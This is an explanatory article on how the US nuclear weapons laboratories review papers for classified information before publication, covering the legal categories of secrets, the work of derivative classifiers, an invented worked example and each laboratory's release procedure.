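# Publication Review at the US Nuclear Weapons Laboratories

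## The laboratories, the law and the categories of secret information

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three US laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a second design laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. Those two are responsible for the nuclear explosive. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers most of the rest of the weapon, including the electronics that arm and fire it and the devices that prevent accidental detonation. All three also do a great deal of science that has little to do with weapons, and their staff publish thousands of papers a year. Each paper must pass a set of checks, together called release review, before it is made public. The check for classified information has the heaviest legal consequences.

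The federal government owns the laboratories but does not employ most of the people who work there. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, hires a company to run each one. Triad National Security, a partnership of the research organisation Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California, has run Los Alamos since November 2018. Lawrence Livermore National Security, whose leading partners are the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel, took over Livermore in 2007. National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, a company that Honeywell formed for the job, took over Sandia in 2017. The arrangement dates from 1943, when the Army hired the University of California to run Los Alamos. NNSA now spends over $20 billion a year on nine contracts to run its sites, according to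 *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a September 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

Weapons laboratories have practical reasons to publish. A young physicist's career depends on published work, so a laboratory that kept everything secret would struggle to hire one. Publication also lets people without security clearances criticize the work. This has mattered more since 1992, when the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing and the laboratories began to rely on computer simulations to judge whether the weapons still work. Much of the physics in those simulations, such as how metals behave under extreme pressure, has unclassified parts that outside specialists can check. Some of the laboratories' work is civilian science, such as the Los Alamos project that grew into GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences.

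The law also supports openness. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the main statute on nuclear secrecy, directs the government to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" about atomic energy. Los Alamos states in a notice on its released documents that it "strongly supports academic freedom and a researcher's right to publish". The notice appears, for example, in Sinkula's *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2018), a publicly released manual for the trained employees who decide whether a document contains classified information.

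### How review began

Physicists themselves began the review of nuclear papers, before the laboratories existed. After German chemists discovered fission at the end of 1938, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, urged his colleagues to keep quiet about chain reactions. He failed in 1939, when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its measurements of the neutrons that fission releases and the Americans then published theirs. By the summer of 1940 the war had changed physicists' minds. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged through the National Research Council for journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper proposing that neutrons could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissile element, and the *Physical Review* printed it only in 1946. The scheme was voluntary and did not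 stop every sensitive paper. In June 1940 the same journal published the discovery of element 93, which comes just before plutonium in the periodic table.

The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme to build the bomb, replaced these gentlemen's agreements with military secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each scientist to know only what the job required. When the war ended, the project had a mass of reports. Many covered ordinary chemistry, metallurgy and medicine, and their authors wanted to publish them. Late in 1945 Groves asked Richard Tolman, a Caltech physicist who had served as his scientific adviser, to work out what could be released. Tolman's committee, which included Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Harold Urey, sorted the project's information into what the government could release at once, what it might release later and what it should keep secret.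 Its members doubted that hiding basic science would make the country safer in the long run.

That work produced a written declassification guide, and in 1946 a group of scientists began checking manuscripts against it. The basic method is still used today: a technically trained reviewer compares the paper with a government-approved list, now called a classification guide, that specifies in advance which information is secret.

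Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1946. The Act transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose role the Department of Energy took over in 1977. It also created a legal category of nuclear secrets called Restricted Data. Congress replaced the Act in 1954, mainly to let private companies into nuclear power. That meant giving outsiders access to some of the secrets and declassifying others, but the Restricted Data category remained almost unchanged.

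### Why Restricted Data is "born secret"

GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) gives the definition in the 1954 Act. Restricted Data covers data on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The statute covers all data on these subjects except what the government has declassified or moved to another category. The definition does not require an official to review or mark the information first, so a physicist's new finding about weapon design is Restricted Data as soon as it is made. People call such information "born secret" or "born classified" for this reason.

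In practice, officials have to decide what counts as Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the regulation that carries out the Act, lists areas that the department presumes to be Restricted Data and areas that it presumes to be unclassified. When no guidance covers new information, the director of the department's Office of Classification makes what the regulation calls an initial determination. Until the director decides, the author has to wait, and the document must get at least the protection due to Secret information. Before 2018 the minimum protection was one level lower, and the department raised it on the ground that most Restricted Data is Secret anyway.

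The phrase "born secret" is less accurate for information produced outside the government. A separate section of the regulation covers how the department may classify information that private parties produce without government ownership or control, which suggests that an official has to act to classify it. This difficulty hardly arises for a laboratory paper, since the government pays for the work.

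National Security Information, the other large category of secret information, rests on an executive order, currently Executive Order 13526, and covers defence and foreign relations generally. At a laboratory, as Sinkula explains, that includes some non-nuclear science and technology and defence against terrorism. Unlike Restricted Data, this information becomes secret only when an official with "original classification authority" decides that its release could damage national security. Almost every part of the executive branch has such officials, while only a few people can decide what is Restricted Data.

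Original classification decisions are much rarer than derivative ones, in which someone applies an existing decision to a new document. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* cites government figures of 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones across the government in 2017, the last year with usable data. Every classifier at the laboratories is a derivative classifier, who can only recognise information that the statute or an official elsewhere has already made secret.

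The two systems also differ in how classification ends. National Security Information carries a date or event on which it is due to lose its protection, and the executive order provides for automatic declassification. Restricted Data stays classified, however old it is, until the Department of Energy decides otherwise. Congress tightened the separation in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) requires that any department document containing National Security Information be checked for Restricted Data before the department declassifies or releases it. It also bars the Secretary of Energy from applying automatic declassification where that could release Restricted Data. A president can rewrite the rules for National Security Information by signing a new order, but changing the definition of Restricted Data takes an act of Congress.

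Nuclear secrets make up most of what the department classifies. According to GAO, it classified about 58,000 documents in 2005, and only about a quarter of its classification decisions that year concerned National Security Information.

### The other categories and the three levels

Two smaller categories contain information that was once Restricted Data. Lawyers call the change "transclassification", and its purpose in both cases was to let more people inside the government use the information while keeping it from the public.

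Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. GAO's examples are the size of the stockpile, the weapons' explosive yields and locations, and how the military stores them and keeps them safe. The armed forces that handle the weapons need this information, so the Departments of Energy and Defense share authority over it.

Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information concerns other countries' nuclear programmes, and it was moved to help intelligence agencies share it. The category had no name or marking of its own until 2010. Before then, according to the Department of Energy's 2018 regulation, the documents looked much like National Security Information, and nothing on them showed that they were exempt from automatic declassification. This was a hazard because information about a foreign bomb may also apply to American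 ones.

| Category | Main subject | Legal basis | Automatic declassification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Weapon design; production of nuclear material; its use for energy | Atomic Energy Act | No |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Military use of nuclear weapons | Atomic Energy Act | No |
| Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information | Other countries' nuclear programmes | Atomic Energy Act | No |
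| National Security Information | Defence and foreign relations generally | Executive Order 13526 | Yes, with exceptions |

A category tells the reader what kind of secret a document holds. A level tells how much harm its release could do. For the three nuclear categories, the regulation sets these tests:

- **Top Secret:** the information is vital to national security, and its release could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage".
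- **Secret:** release could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage".
- **Confidential:** release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security".

At every level, the responsible official must be able to identify or describe the harm. National Security Information uses the same three level names and the same tests for the top two levels, but the test for Confidential is simply "damage". It is hard to say how much "undue risk" differs from "damage", and neither is defined numerically.

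A classified document has both a category and a level, so it might be Secret Restricted Data or Confidential National Security Information. The level affects how the laboratory must store the document and how serious a leak would be, but it matters less for publication, because even one Confidential fact is enough to stop a paper. Export control and other laws also restrict some unclassified papers.

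### From statute to contract

Triad is a private company, but a physicist it employs must submit drafts for review under a chain of documents, each more specific than the last.

The Atomic Energy Act is the highest authority. Below it is the 2018 regulation, 10 CFR 1045 (part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). It applies across the government and to anyone who has access to Restricted Data or produces documents that might contain it, so it binds laboratory employees directly. It requires an authorised classifier to review any document that potentially contains Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. Under the older version, people had to submit a document if they believed it might contain Restricted Data, but the Department of Energy dropped that test in 2018 because an author's own belief "may be unreliable". Anyone who knowingly, wilfully or negligently breaks the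 rules and so causes information to be misclassified faces sanctions ranging from a reprimand to criminal penalties.

The Department of Energy's Order 475.2B, *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), covers National Security Information as well as the nuclear categories. It sets out who appoints classifiers, what training they need, how guidance reaches them and how the department inspects their work. A site that generates classified information must have a Classification Officer, who runs its classification programme. NNSA's administrator can add policies for the weapons laboratories unless the Secretary of Energy objects.

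An order of this kind instructs the department's own offices and does not automatically bind a private employer. The department therefore attaches a Contractor Requirements Document, a version of the rules written for companies, which contracting officers must put into every contract that may generate classified information. Once Triad or Honeywell's subsidiary signs, the rules become contractual obligations. The contractor also has a financial reason to comply, because managers must, under the order, consider classification performance when they set its award fee, the part of its payment that depends on how well it does. The company then turns the obligations into its own workplace rules. At Los Alamos these are in policy P204-3, *Classification of Matter*, and the laboratory's Classification Officer has sole responsibility for running the programme.

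A company employee applying company policy therefore makes a decision that has the force of federal secrecy law. The company can decide how to organise the work, but it has almost no discretion over what counts as secret.

### What is in force in late 2026

Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, still applies. Congress referred to it by number in the December 2025 statute, and in August 2026 the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) made one of the department's directors responsible for running its information security programme under the order. The 2014 order is also old enough to raise the question of whether it still applies.

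That document, a new security order dated 5 August 2026, is also the best evidence on Order 475.2B. It cancelled eight older orders but not Order 475.2B, which it lists among its references along with 10 CFR 1045.

On 13 August, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) announced a wider rewrite of the directives that govern the department's laboratories. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in November, legislators said the department had revised 46 directives and cancelled four, and they asked its inspector general to find out whether contractors had too much influence over the changes. Neither the announcement nor the letter mentions Order 475.2B. The order was very probably still in force in late 2026, though the department may have revised it in August.

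Even cancelling the order would not have immediately released the laboratories from its requirements. Under a standard clause in the department's orders, requirements already written into a contract stay in effect until someone changes the contract.

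## How a reviewer decides whether a paper contains classified information

The derivative classifiers at Los Alamos are almost always senior scientists or engineers who know the field they review. A manager must nominate them in writing and specify the subjects they will cover. According to Sinkula, a candidate must hold a Q clearance, the higher of the Department of Energy's two security clearances, and must already be competent in those subjects. After the candidate takes a training course and passes a test on the principles of classification, the Classification Office makes the appointment in writing. Classifiers attend refresher training every year and take another test every two years. Under Order 475.2B, those who miss the retraining required every two years lose their authority until they complete it, and they lose the appointment if they still haven't done so after another 90 days.

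Los Alamos trains its own classifiers. A Department of Energy (2022) report on the department's classification guidance describes the tests for classifiers at headquarters. Candidates read sentences or paragraphs, decide the level and category of each, and cite the rule that justifies the answer. Every test question has a correct answer, which is not always true of a real paper. Candidates who want authority across many subjects must pass more than 30 of these tests, which cover nearly 50 guides.

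A derivative classifier's powers are narrow. Sinkula's handbook forbids classifiers to:

- classify information that no guidance covers, or go beyond a reasonable interpretation of the guidance;
- classify documents outside their own expertise or authority;
- declassify a document or lower its level;
- judge whether a paper contains export-controlled or personal information, which other reviewers check.

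Classifiers should also decline to review a paper if they do not feel expert enough to judge it, even when it falls within their official subject areas. Those who stay within these limits and interpret the guidance reasonably face no penalty for an honest mistake.

Most derivative classifiers cannot approve a paper from a classified subject area for publication. The Department of Energy reserves that review for the Classification Officer and for classifiers with written permission to do it. At Los Alamos, analysts in the Classification Office do this review as one step in the release system. They use the same guides and reasoning as other classifiers.

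### Guides and bulletins

A classification guide consists of entries called topics. Each topic describes a piece of information and states whether it is classified and, if so, at what level and in what category. For National Security Information, the guide also gives the reason for classification and a date or event for declassification. A reviewer can confidently approve information that a topic lists as unclassified.

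The Department of Energy had 128 guides at the end of its 2022 review. Of these, 88 contained a total of 3,374 topics on National Security Information. The review did not assess the topics on nuclear information. It recommended lengthening the period of secrecy for 12 topics and shortening it for none.

Analysts at the department's Office of Classification write the guides with groups of specialists, including some from the laboratories. Before writing any guidance, new analysts typically spend up to three months reviewing documents full-time to learn how hard guidance can be to apply. A laboratory's Classification Officer can draft a more detailed local guide, but headquarters must approve it. Someone must read each guide cover to cover at least every five years.

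A new guide can take a long time to write, so the department also issues classification bulletins, which it treats as guides of limited scope. A bulletin can announce that something has become classified or unclassified, or explain how to interpret an existing topic. The department later incorporates the bulletin's content into the relevant guide. One dispute over an article by a Los Alamos employee involved such a bulletin.

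Only derivative classifiers may hold the full guides, because applying the guides takes difficult judgement. Other employees can consult extracts that contain broad guidance and the reasons for secrecy. An author who is not a classifier therefore cannot check a draft against the guides' detailed topics before submitting it.

### From the subject to the decision

The review starts with the paper's subject. In the notice *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*, UCOR, the contractor that cleans up the department's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, defines a classified subject area as any area for which classification guidance exists. A paper in such an area needs review even if everything in it is unclassified. At Los Alamos, a paper can skip classification review if it falls within a Designated Unclassified Subject Area, a field the laboratory has declared free of classified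 content.

The reviewer next checks whether the paper falls within his or her authority and whether any of the information might belong to another agency or a foreign government. For a paper on work for the Defense Department, for example, the reviewer may need that department's classification guide or a joint one.

The reviewer then looks for topics that cover what the paper discusses and checks whether the text reveals what they protect, even if the wording differs. The *Introduction* to the department's classification rules in the Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything that "contains or reveals" classified information. A paper can therefore reveal a secret number without stating it. For example, if a paper gives a vehicle's range and fuel consumption, the reader can work out the size of its tank.

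Sinkula advises classifiers to ask how people use the information, what a reader could infer from it and its context, and whether it would reveal something classified when combined with other unclassified facts. The answers depend on who the reader is. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on the Federation of American Scientists website, the classification specialist Arvin Quist writes that the reviewer should assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related information the government has released. To apply that standard, a reviewer must know the public literature as well as the classified information.

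If a topic applies, it gives the level and category. The reviewer decides these for the title, the abstract and the whole document. When a document contains several kinds of classified information, it takes the highest level and the highest category of anything in it. A report with one Secret fact about conventional defence and one Confidential fact about weapon design becomes Secret Restricted Data, although neither fact has that classification by itself.

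Sinkula warns that information may be classified even when no guide mentions it. However, the reviewer can treat information as unclassified if it has no technical or programmatic content, or if it is identical to something the government has officially released. A statement in a congressional hearing does not necessarily count as official release.

### When no topic fits

If two topics fit a fact equally well but set different classification levels, the reviewer must use the stricter one until the Classification Office clarifies the guidance. If no topic fits, the reviewer asks the Classification Office, which may know of another guide. The laboratory sends questions it cannot answer to headquarters through the department's field office.

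For nuclear information, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* sets deadlines for the director of the Office of Classification. (The initials in the title stand for the three nuclear categories.) Within 30 days of receiving the document, the director must decide whether existing guidance covers the information. If not, the director has 90 days from receipt to decide whether the information is Restricted Data. Where appropriate, the decision should then go into a guide so that the next reviewer has a topic to use.

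The director has much more discretion than a derivative classifier. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* lists what the director must consider. Some considerations favour secrecy, such as the risk that publication would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon. Others favour release, such as the value of the information to public debate and economic growth. The director must also consider whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would make the classification system less credible.

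The starting presumption depends on the paper's subject. Under the rules, basic science is presumed to be unclassified, including theoretical and experimental physics, chemistry and materials science. The properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are presumed to be Restricted Data if they are "principally useful only" for designing and analysing weapons. Either presumption could plausibly apply to a paper on how a metal behaves under extreme pressure, depending on the metal, the pressure and who else would use the data.

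A derivative classifier who is unsure whether a document is classified must protect it as if it were, but the director may not classify new information if there is "significant doubt" about the need. An author with a new kind of result may therefore wait for months and then learn that the result was never classified.

In 2022, only ten department officials had original classification authority for National Security Information. One of them, the same director, made almost all of the decisions.

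### Facts that become classified together

A document can be classified because it connects facts that are harmless separately but reveal a secret together. Classifiers call this classification by association. FAS's *Classification of Associations of Information*, another chapter by Quist, gives the example of a piece of hardware that anyone can buy. The hardware is unclassified, but a record of its delivery to a factory that makes only one secret product may be classified, because it shows what goes into the product. A visitor log can also reveal what a secret project is about if it names a scientist who has spent a whole career on one narrow specialty.

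A derivative classifier may classify an association only if it reveals something that an existing guide topic protects. The current regulation presumes that the mere presence of a material at a named Department of Energy site is unclassified, although Quist had warned that environmental monitoring data could link a chemical to secret work at a site.

The department's "keystone principle" forbids dividing classified information into parts that are all unclassified, so authors may not split a secret between two harmless papers. Quist compares the secret to a picture cut into puzzle pieces. At least one piece must stay classified, or anyone could collect the pieces and rebuild the picture. With an association, the piece to protect may be the link itself. A material and a project can both be public as long as nothing published connects them, including a shared project name or a line in the acknowledgements.

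A large number of similar, unclassified items may become classified by compilation because of how someone has selected or arranged them, or because the set is complete. A derivative classifier can classify a compilation only when a guide has a topic for it. Otherwise the director decides or, for National Security Information, an original classifier does.

Quist argues that a plain compilation of unclassified facts should never be classified. An adversary can gather the same facts, so secrecy costs money without protecting anything. If the complete set is dangerous, the keystone principle implies that some of the facts should have been classified from the start. The Atomic Energy Commission took this view in a 1958 bulletin: "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified." Quist makes an exception when an expert has added something, for example by picking out the reliable measurements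 from many poor ones.

He also describes a problem with partial lists. If the location of one missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 is classified, a reviewer may not know how to treat a list of 23, or of 499. Some guides have classified any list that is "substantially complete", but a derivative classifier who decides that this means 90% has made a new rule, and only an original classifier may make one.

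In a case decided in 1982, a reporter had asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 of the Army's major combat units. An Army regulation at the time described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release the full set, reasoning that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed the decision, accepting that the full set was more sensitive than the ratings of a single unit. By then the Army had changed its regulation to classify the ratings of single units too, which is the remedy Quist recommends.

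Quist's argument is strongest when outsiders can easily collect the facts. He considers the objection that a finished list saves an adversary real work when the facts are scattered and hard to find, but rejects it unless making the list took expertise. Today's rules prevent a derivative classifier from classifying a compilation on his or her own judgement, though they do not go as far as Quist wanted.

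### An invented example

Suppose government couriers carry documents in cases fitted with an electronic seal called the Heron. When someone opens the case, a plastic film inside the seal stretches and produces a small voltage, which the seal records. The seal, the film and the guide below are fictional.

| Topic | Information | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The existence and purpose of the Heron | Unclassified |
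| 2 | The identity of the film in the Heron | Confidential National Security Information |
| 3 | The temperature below which the Heron fails to detect an opening | Secret National Security Information |
| 4 | Film performance data that would significantly help someone to defeat the Heron | Confidential National Security Information |

A group of materials scientists submits this abstract:

> We stretched samples of Velin-6, a commercial polymer film, and measured the voltage they produced at temperatures from −60 °C to 40 °C. The voltage was steady down to −20 °C, then declined, and disappeared below −48 °C. Adding 2% of a softening agent restored the voltage. The samples came from production stock for the Heron courier seal.

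A classification guide covers seals, so the paper is in a classified subject area. The reviewer, who has authority for that area, accepts the name "Heron" because topic 1 makes the seal's existence unclassified. Velin-6 is an ordinary commercial product. But the paper's last sentence reveals that Velin-6 is the film in the Heron, which is a classified association under topic 2.

More seriously, an expert reader could infer from the abstract that the Heron stops working below −48 °C, which topic 3 protects as Secret. The abstract does not mention the temperature at which the seal fails, but the reviewer knows that the film is the Heron's only sensor and that the seal has no heater. A reviewer who knew about polymers but not seals might miss the inference. If the Heron had a second sensor that worked in the cold, the same wording would not reveal the failure temperature. As written, the abstract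 is Secret National Security Information.

The obvious remedy is to delete the last sentence. Topics 2 and 3 then no longer apply, provided nothing else in the paper points to the Heron. Topic 4 is harder because it is broad enough that two competent reviewers, say Ortiz and Lund, could read it differently.

Ortiz considers the shortened abstract unclassified because it describes a product anyone can buy and put in a freezer, and gives the reader no reason to think of courier seals. Lund considers it Confidential because two of the scientists have given public talks about the Heron. A person who wanted to defeat the seal would look up their other papers, guess which film the seal contains and learn how far to chill it.

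Topic 4 supports both readings because it does not specify whether to judge the abstract alone or together with everything already public, and it does not define "significantly". Quist assumes an expert reader, which favours Lund, since such a reader would know about the talks. Ortiz could reply that anyone who had guessed the film could make the same measurements in an afternoon, so the paper would not help much.

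Ortiz and Lund would take the question to the Classification Office, which interprets broad topics and can overrule either of them. Until it answered, the laboratory would protect the shortened draft as Confidential. If the office agreed with Ortiz, deleting the last sentence would be enough. If it agreed with Lund, the authors would have to change the science they reported. Assuming they had also tested other films, they might write:

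> We stretched samples of four commercial polymer films and measured the voltage they produced at temperatures from −20 °C to 40 °C. All four gave a steady voltage throughout this range.

This version does not single out Velin-6 or show where it fails. It also leaves out the paper's two most interesting results, the loss of voltage in the cold and the way to restore it. The authors could put those in a separate classified report for colleagues with clearances. For nuclear information, the federal regulation similarly recommends putting the secret material in a classified addendum so that the public can see the rest. The authors could not publish the cold-weather results in one paper and identify the Heron's film in another.

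Sinkula warns that the electronic file of a redacted classified document stays classified until an approved program has cleaned it, because word processors can keep deleted text in the file.

If reviewers kept disagreeing on this point, headquarters could issue a bulletin limiting topic 4 to measurements on a complete Heron seal. This would adopt Ortiz's reading and make later reviewers more likely to agree. But the narrower topic would no longer cover a paper that described a new way to defeat the seal based on tests of the film alone.

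## The steps from a finished draft to public release

A laboratory must check a paper for more than classified information before releasing it. Under Order 241.1B, the Department of Energy (DOE) directive on scientific and technical information, reviewers must also look for export-controlled information, intellectual property and personal information, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025). A Releasing Official must then make sure the document carries any restrictions it needs before the public can see it. Each laboratory has its own procedure for meeting these requirements, and more is public about the one at Los Alamos than about the other two.

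### One paper at Los Alamos

Los Alamos authors submit papers through an internal website called RASSTI, the Review and Approval System for Scientific and Technical Information. *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles* (Templeton, 2021) explains the website screen by screen for the staff of the laboratory's classified library, who publish articles and historical photographs online.

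Suppose a physicist has finished a paper on how tin melts under shock, and classification guidance exists for the subject. On the first screen she enters the authors, title, document type, place of publication, sponsor and any outside partner with a research agreement. The title must exactly match the one in the attached file. If the paper has more than 15 authors, she may shorten the list, but she must include the first author and everyone from Los Alamos. *What can I do in RASSTI* (Cain, 2021) warns authors that the Classification Office compares the names on the form with those on the paper.

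She must also state whether the paper describes anything patentable. An inventor in the United States has a year after publication to apply for a patent, but in many other countries publishing before applying rules out a patent. In 1995 the Classification Office, then called the Classification Group, sent the laboratory's publications to the patent lawyers for a required review, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Designated Unclassified Subject Areas (DUSAs) Program Information and User's Guide* (1995). Templeton describes only the yes-or-no question and tells the library's staff to answer "No" for their articles. It is unclear whether the lawyers still see every paper.

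On the second screen, the physicist chooses a full review and names two reviewers: a derivative classifier and her "responsible line manager". They cannot be the same person. She uploads the paper as a PDF, chooses whether the department's technical information office may release it, and sets a deadline for the reviewers.

The paper then goes to three readers:

1. The derivative classifier compares it with the classification guides.
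2. The line manager reviews it. Managers can also decide that a paper contains sensitive unclassified information, even where no classification guide covers the point. Sinkula's handbook does not let classifiers make that judgement.
3. An analyst in the Classification Office reviews it and, if it passes, assigns its release number.

Other reviewers check for export-controlled information. The physicist gets an email each time one of the three readers finishes. *How do I change my DC or RLM after I have submitted* (Cain, 2020) explains that she can replace the classifier or the manager while the paper is with that person. This helps when a reviewer is away. An author could also use it to drop a sceptical classifier, though the Classification Office would still read the paper afterwards.

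The release number begins with "LA-UR", for Los Alamos Unlimited Release, followed by the year and a serial number. Sinkula's handbook is LA-UR-18-21417, but its inner title page still has the placeholder "LA-UR-18-xxxxx", presumably because she had to submit the text before it had a number. On a 2009 library web page, Los Alamos National Laboratory listed journal articles, book chapters, talks and web postings among the things that receive LA-UR numbers. Some work never appears anywhere else, and other researchers cite it by its number. Old photographs and films also go through RASSTI, and one of Templeton's sample titles is "Untitled Video – J. Robert Oppenheimer drinks a martini".

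The laboratory must finish its review before a paper leaves the site, so the paper goes to a journal only afterward. The journal's referees may then ask for new material. At Oak Ridge, UCOR tells its staff that adding information to a reviewed document makes it a new document, which needs another review. UCOR works under the same DOE order as Los Alamos, so the physicist would probably have to submit her paper for review again if she added new measurements.

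The last step is deposit with DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), which runs a public database of the research the department pays for. The deposit doesn't always happen. In 2009 the Los Alamos library was still emailing authors to ask for their files, and some LA-UR documents never reached OSTI because access was restricted or no electronic copy was available.

### The second reader in the Classification Office

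The physicist's paper gets two classification reviews because it is in a classified subject area and she wants to publish it. Sinkula explains that a page on Los Alamos's internal network needs review by only one derivative classifier. Testimony before Congress, like a published paper, needs the Classification Office's review. UCOR's *be sure public release items receive appropriate reviews* applies the same requirement at Oak Ridge, even to a briefing that members of the public attend.

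A laboratory can correct the marking on an internal report and collect the copies, but it cannot recall a journal article. The first review is also imperfect, because the author chooses the classifier, who may be a close colleague, and the classifier has authority only over certain subjects. A shock physicist might not notice that a number in the paper also reveals something about a different weapons programme.

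The Classification Office is better placed to notice problems than derivative classifiers, who are volunteers and review documents alongside their own research. Each of the office's analysts is an expert in at least one classified programme and learns about the others, and the analysts meet to discuss hard cases (Del Mauro, 2023, *Protecting the enterprise*).

The Classification Office, which reviews a dataset after the derivative classifier, may see less of it. An author who wants to put data in a public repository can upload a short description with a few examples. Cain (2020), in *How can I submit a dataset for review through RASSTI?*, tells such authors to make sure that their reviewers can access the data itself. The Classification Office then reviews the description and may contact the author with questions. If the full dataset revealed classified information that the examples did not,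 the derivative classifier might be the only person likely to find it.

The rule also makes all publication in classified subject areas depend on one small office. In 2019 that office was losing experts faster than it could replace them. Diana Hollis, an analyst about to retire, warned the laboratory's leaders at the annual meeting of derivative classifiers. She held up a book and a magazine that Los Alamos had published and told them, "You don't get to publish these without experts in classification." The laboratory then put her in charge of the office, and she hired a new team of scientists and engineers.

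### The shortcut for unclassified subjects

A biologist at Los Alamos who studies protein structure can usually avoid both classification reviews because her field is a Designated Unclassified Subject Area (DUSA). Under the 1995 Los Alamos guide, DOE had to approve each DUSA. Anyone at the laboratory could propose one by supplying a definition, a list of exclusions and a justification. The fields approved by then included the human genome, geothermal energy, particle accelerators and the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. Each approval applied to one laboratory, so a Los Alamos author could not rely on one of Livermore's DUSAs.

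The author decides whether a paper qualifies. On the paper forms used in 1995, authors wrote a code such as GENOME or FOSSIL where the classifier would otherwise have signed. They did this to certify that the area's definition covered everything in the paper. Any laboratory employee who knew the area and its limits could certify a paper this way, but visitors and outside collaborators needed written authorisation from a manager.

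Two sets of exclusions limit the shortcut. The general ones apply to every DUSA. In 1995 they ruled out information related to:

- nuclear explosives, or other testing that supports weapons programmes;
- naval reactors, the production of nuclear material and inertial confinement fusion;
- foreign intelligence, arms-control negotiations and the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- security at DOE sites;
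- company secrets, export-controlled data and private personal information;
- work for an outside sponsor that has not let the laboratory decide on release.

Each area also has its own exclusions. The accelerator DUSA covered almost everything about designing and running particle accelerators, but not their use in making tritium for weapons. The molecular biology DUSA excluded organisms that might be used in biological warfare.

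One general exclusion, for any information "having a classified application, whether or not stated", is hard for authors to apply. An author without a clearance may have no way of knowing that a secret programme uses a similar method, and cannot check the full guides. Under the 1995 rules, authors were not to use a DUSA if they had any doubt. Those who used one wrongly could lose the right to use any DUSA, and could face a security infraction if the paper turned out to contain classified or sensitive information. No classifier reads a DUSA paper before publication, and the penalties come only afterwards, so preventing a disclosure depends on how well DOE has drawn the DUSA boundaries and how cautious authors are.

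In 1995 a DUSA paper still needed a release number, a patent review, a place in the archive and a copy for OSTI, like any other paper. It also had to pass any peer review that the author's part of the laboratory required. The DUSA shortcut was still in use in 2021, when Cain distinguished DUSA submissions from those that get a "Full Review". The list of areas and exclusions may have changed since 1995.

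### Livermore and Sandia

The other two laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, check for much the same things but divide the work differently. The fullest public list of Livermore's reviewers is for software and appears in Lee's poster *Releasing Open Source Software at the Lab*. Public information about Sandia's procedure comes mostly from training material dated 2007 to 2013.

| | Los Alamos | Livermore (software) | Sandia |
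|---|---|---|---|
| System | RASSTI | eSoftware | Review and Approval |
| Reviewers | Derivative classifier, line manager, Classification Office | Derivative classifier, the directorate that paid for the work, Innovation and Partnerships Office, Office of Classification and Export Control | Derivative classifier, Classification Office, line manager |
| Last to approve | Classification Office | Not stated | Line manager |
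| Release number begins | LA-UR | LLNL | SAND |

At Livermore, one office handles both classification and export control. The sponsor's side of the laboratory conducts its own review, and the partnerships office handles licensing. Papers appear to go through a similar set of offices. For their 2025 report, the inspector general's staff examined the release of one Livermore article and found that it had passed through several offices, including those for classification and export control.

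Sandia National Laboratories combines its checks in a single process called Review and Approval. According to its *2013 Annual Awareness Training* (2013), the process covers classification, other sensitive information, intellectual property, the rights of outside partners and export control. Under a checklist in Sandia's *OAA New Hire Training* (2012), authors prepare for the review by getting their partners' permission and finding out whether anyone has filed a form disclosing a possible invention.

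The line manager has a larger role at Sandia. Sandia National Laboratories' *Guide to Completing Sandia's Review & Approval Online Form* (2007), written for summer interns, describes the manager's review as the last one before a paper receives its SAND number. The guide adds that the derivative classifier "is usually the line manager". If one person filled both roles, the paper had one fewer independent reader than it would have had at Los Alamos, which forbids the combination. By 2012 Sandia told authors to choose the most knowledgeable manager and classifier, even if they worked elsewhere in the laboratory.

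A Sandia reviewer who requested a change might not see the revised version. The employee responsible for the submission could click a button to confirm that the authors would make the change, and the system then issued the number. This saved a round of review when the correction was a misspelt name, but it was riskier when the reviewer had asked the authors to remove a sensitive measurement.

Sandia also has DUSAs. Its 2007 guide for interns told everyone outside the Combustion Research Facility, which studies how fuels burn, to answer that their work was not in a DUSA. The 2012 checklist has a space for the name of the DUSA's "approving manager", so Sandia authors, unlike those at Los Alamos, did not certify their papers alone.

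### How long review takes

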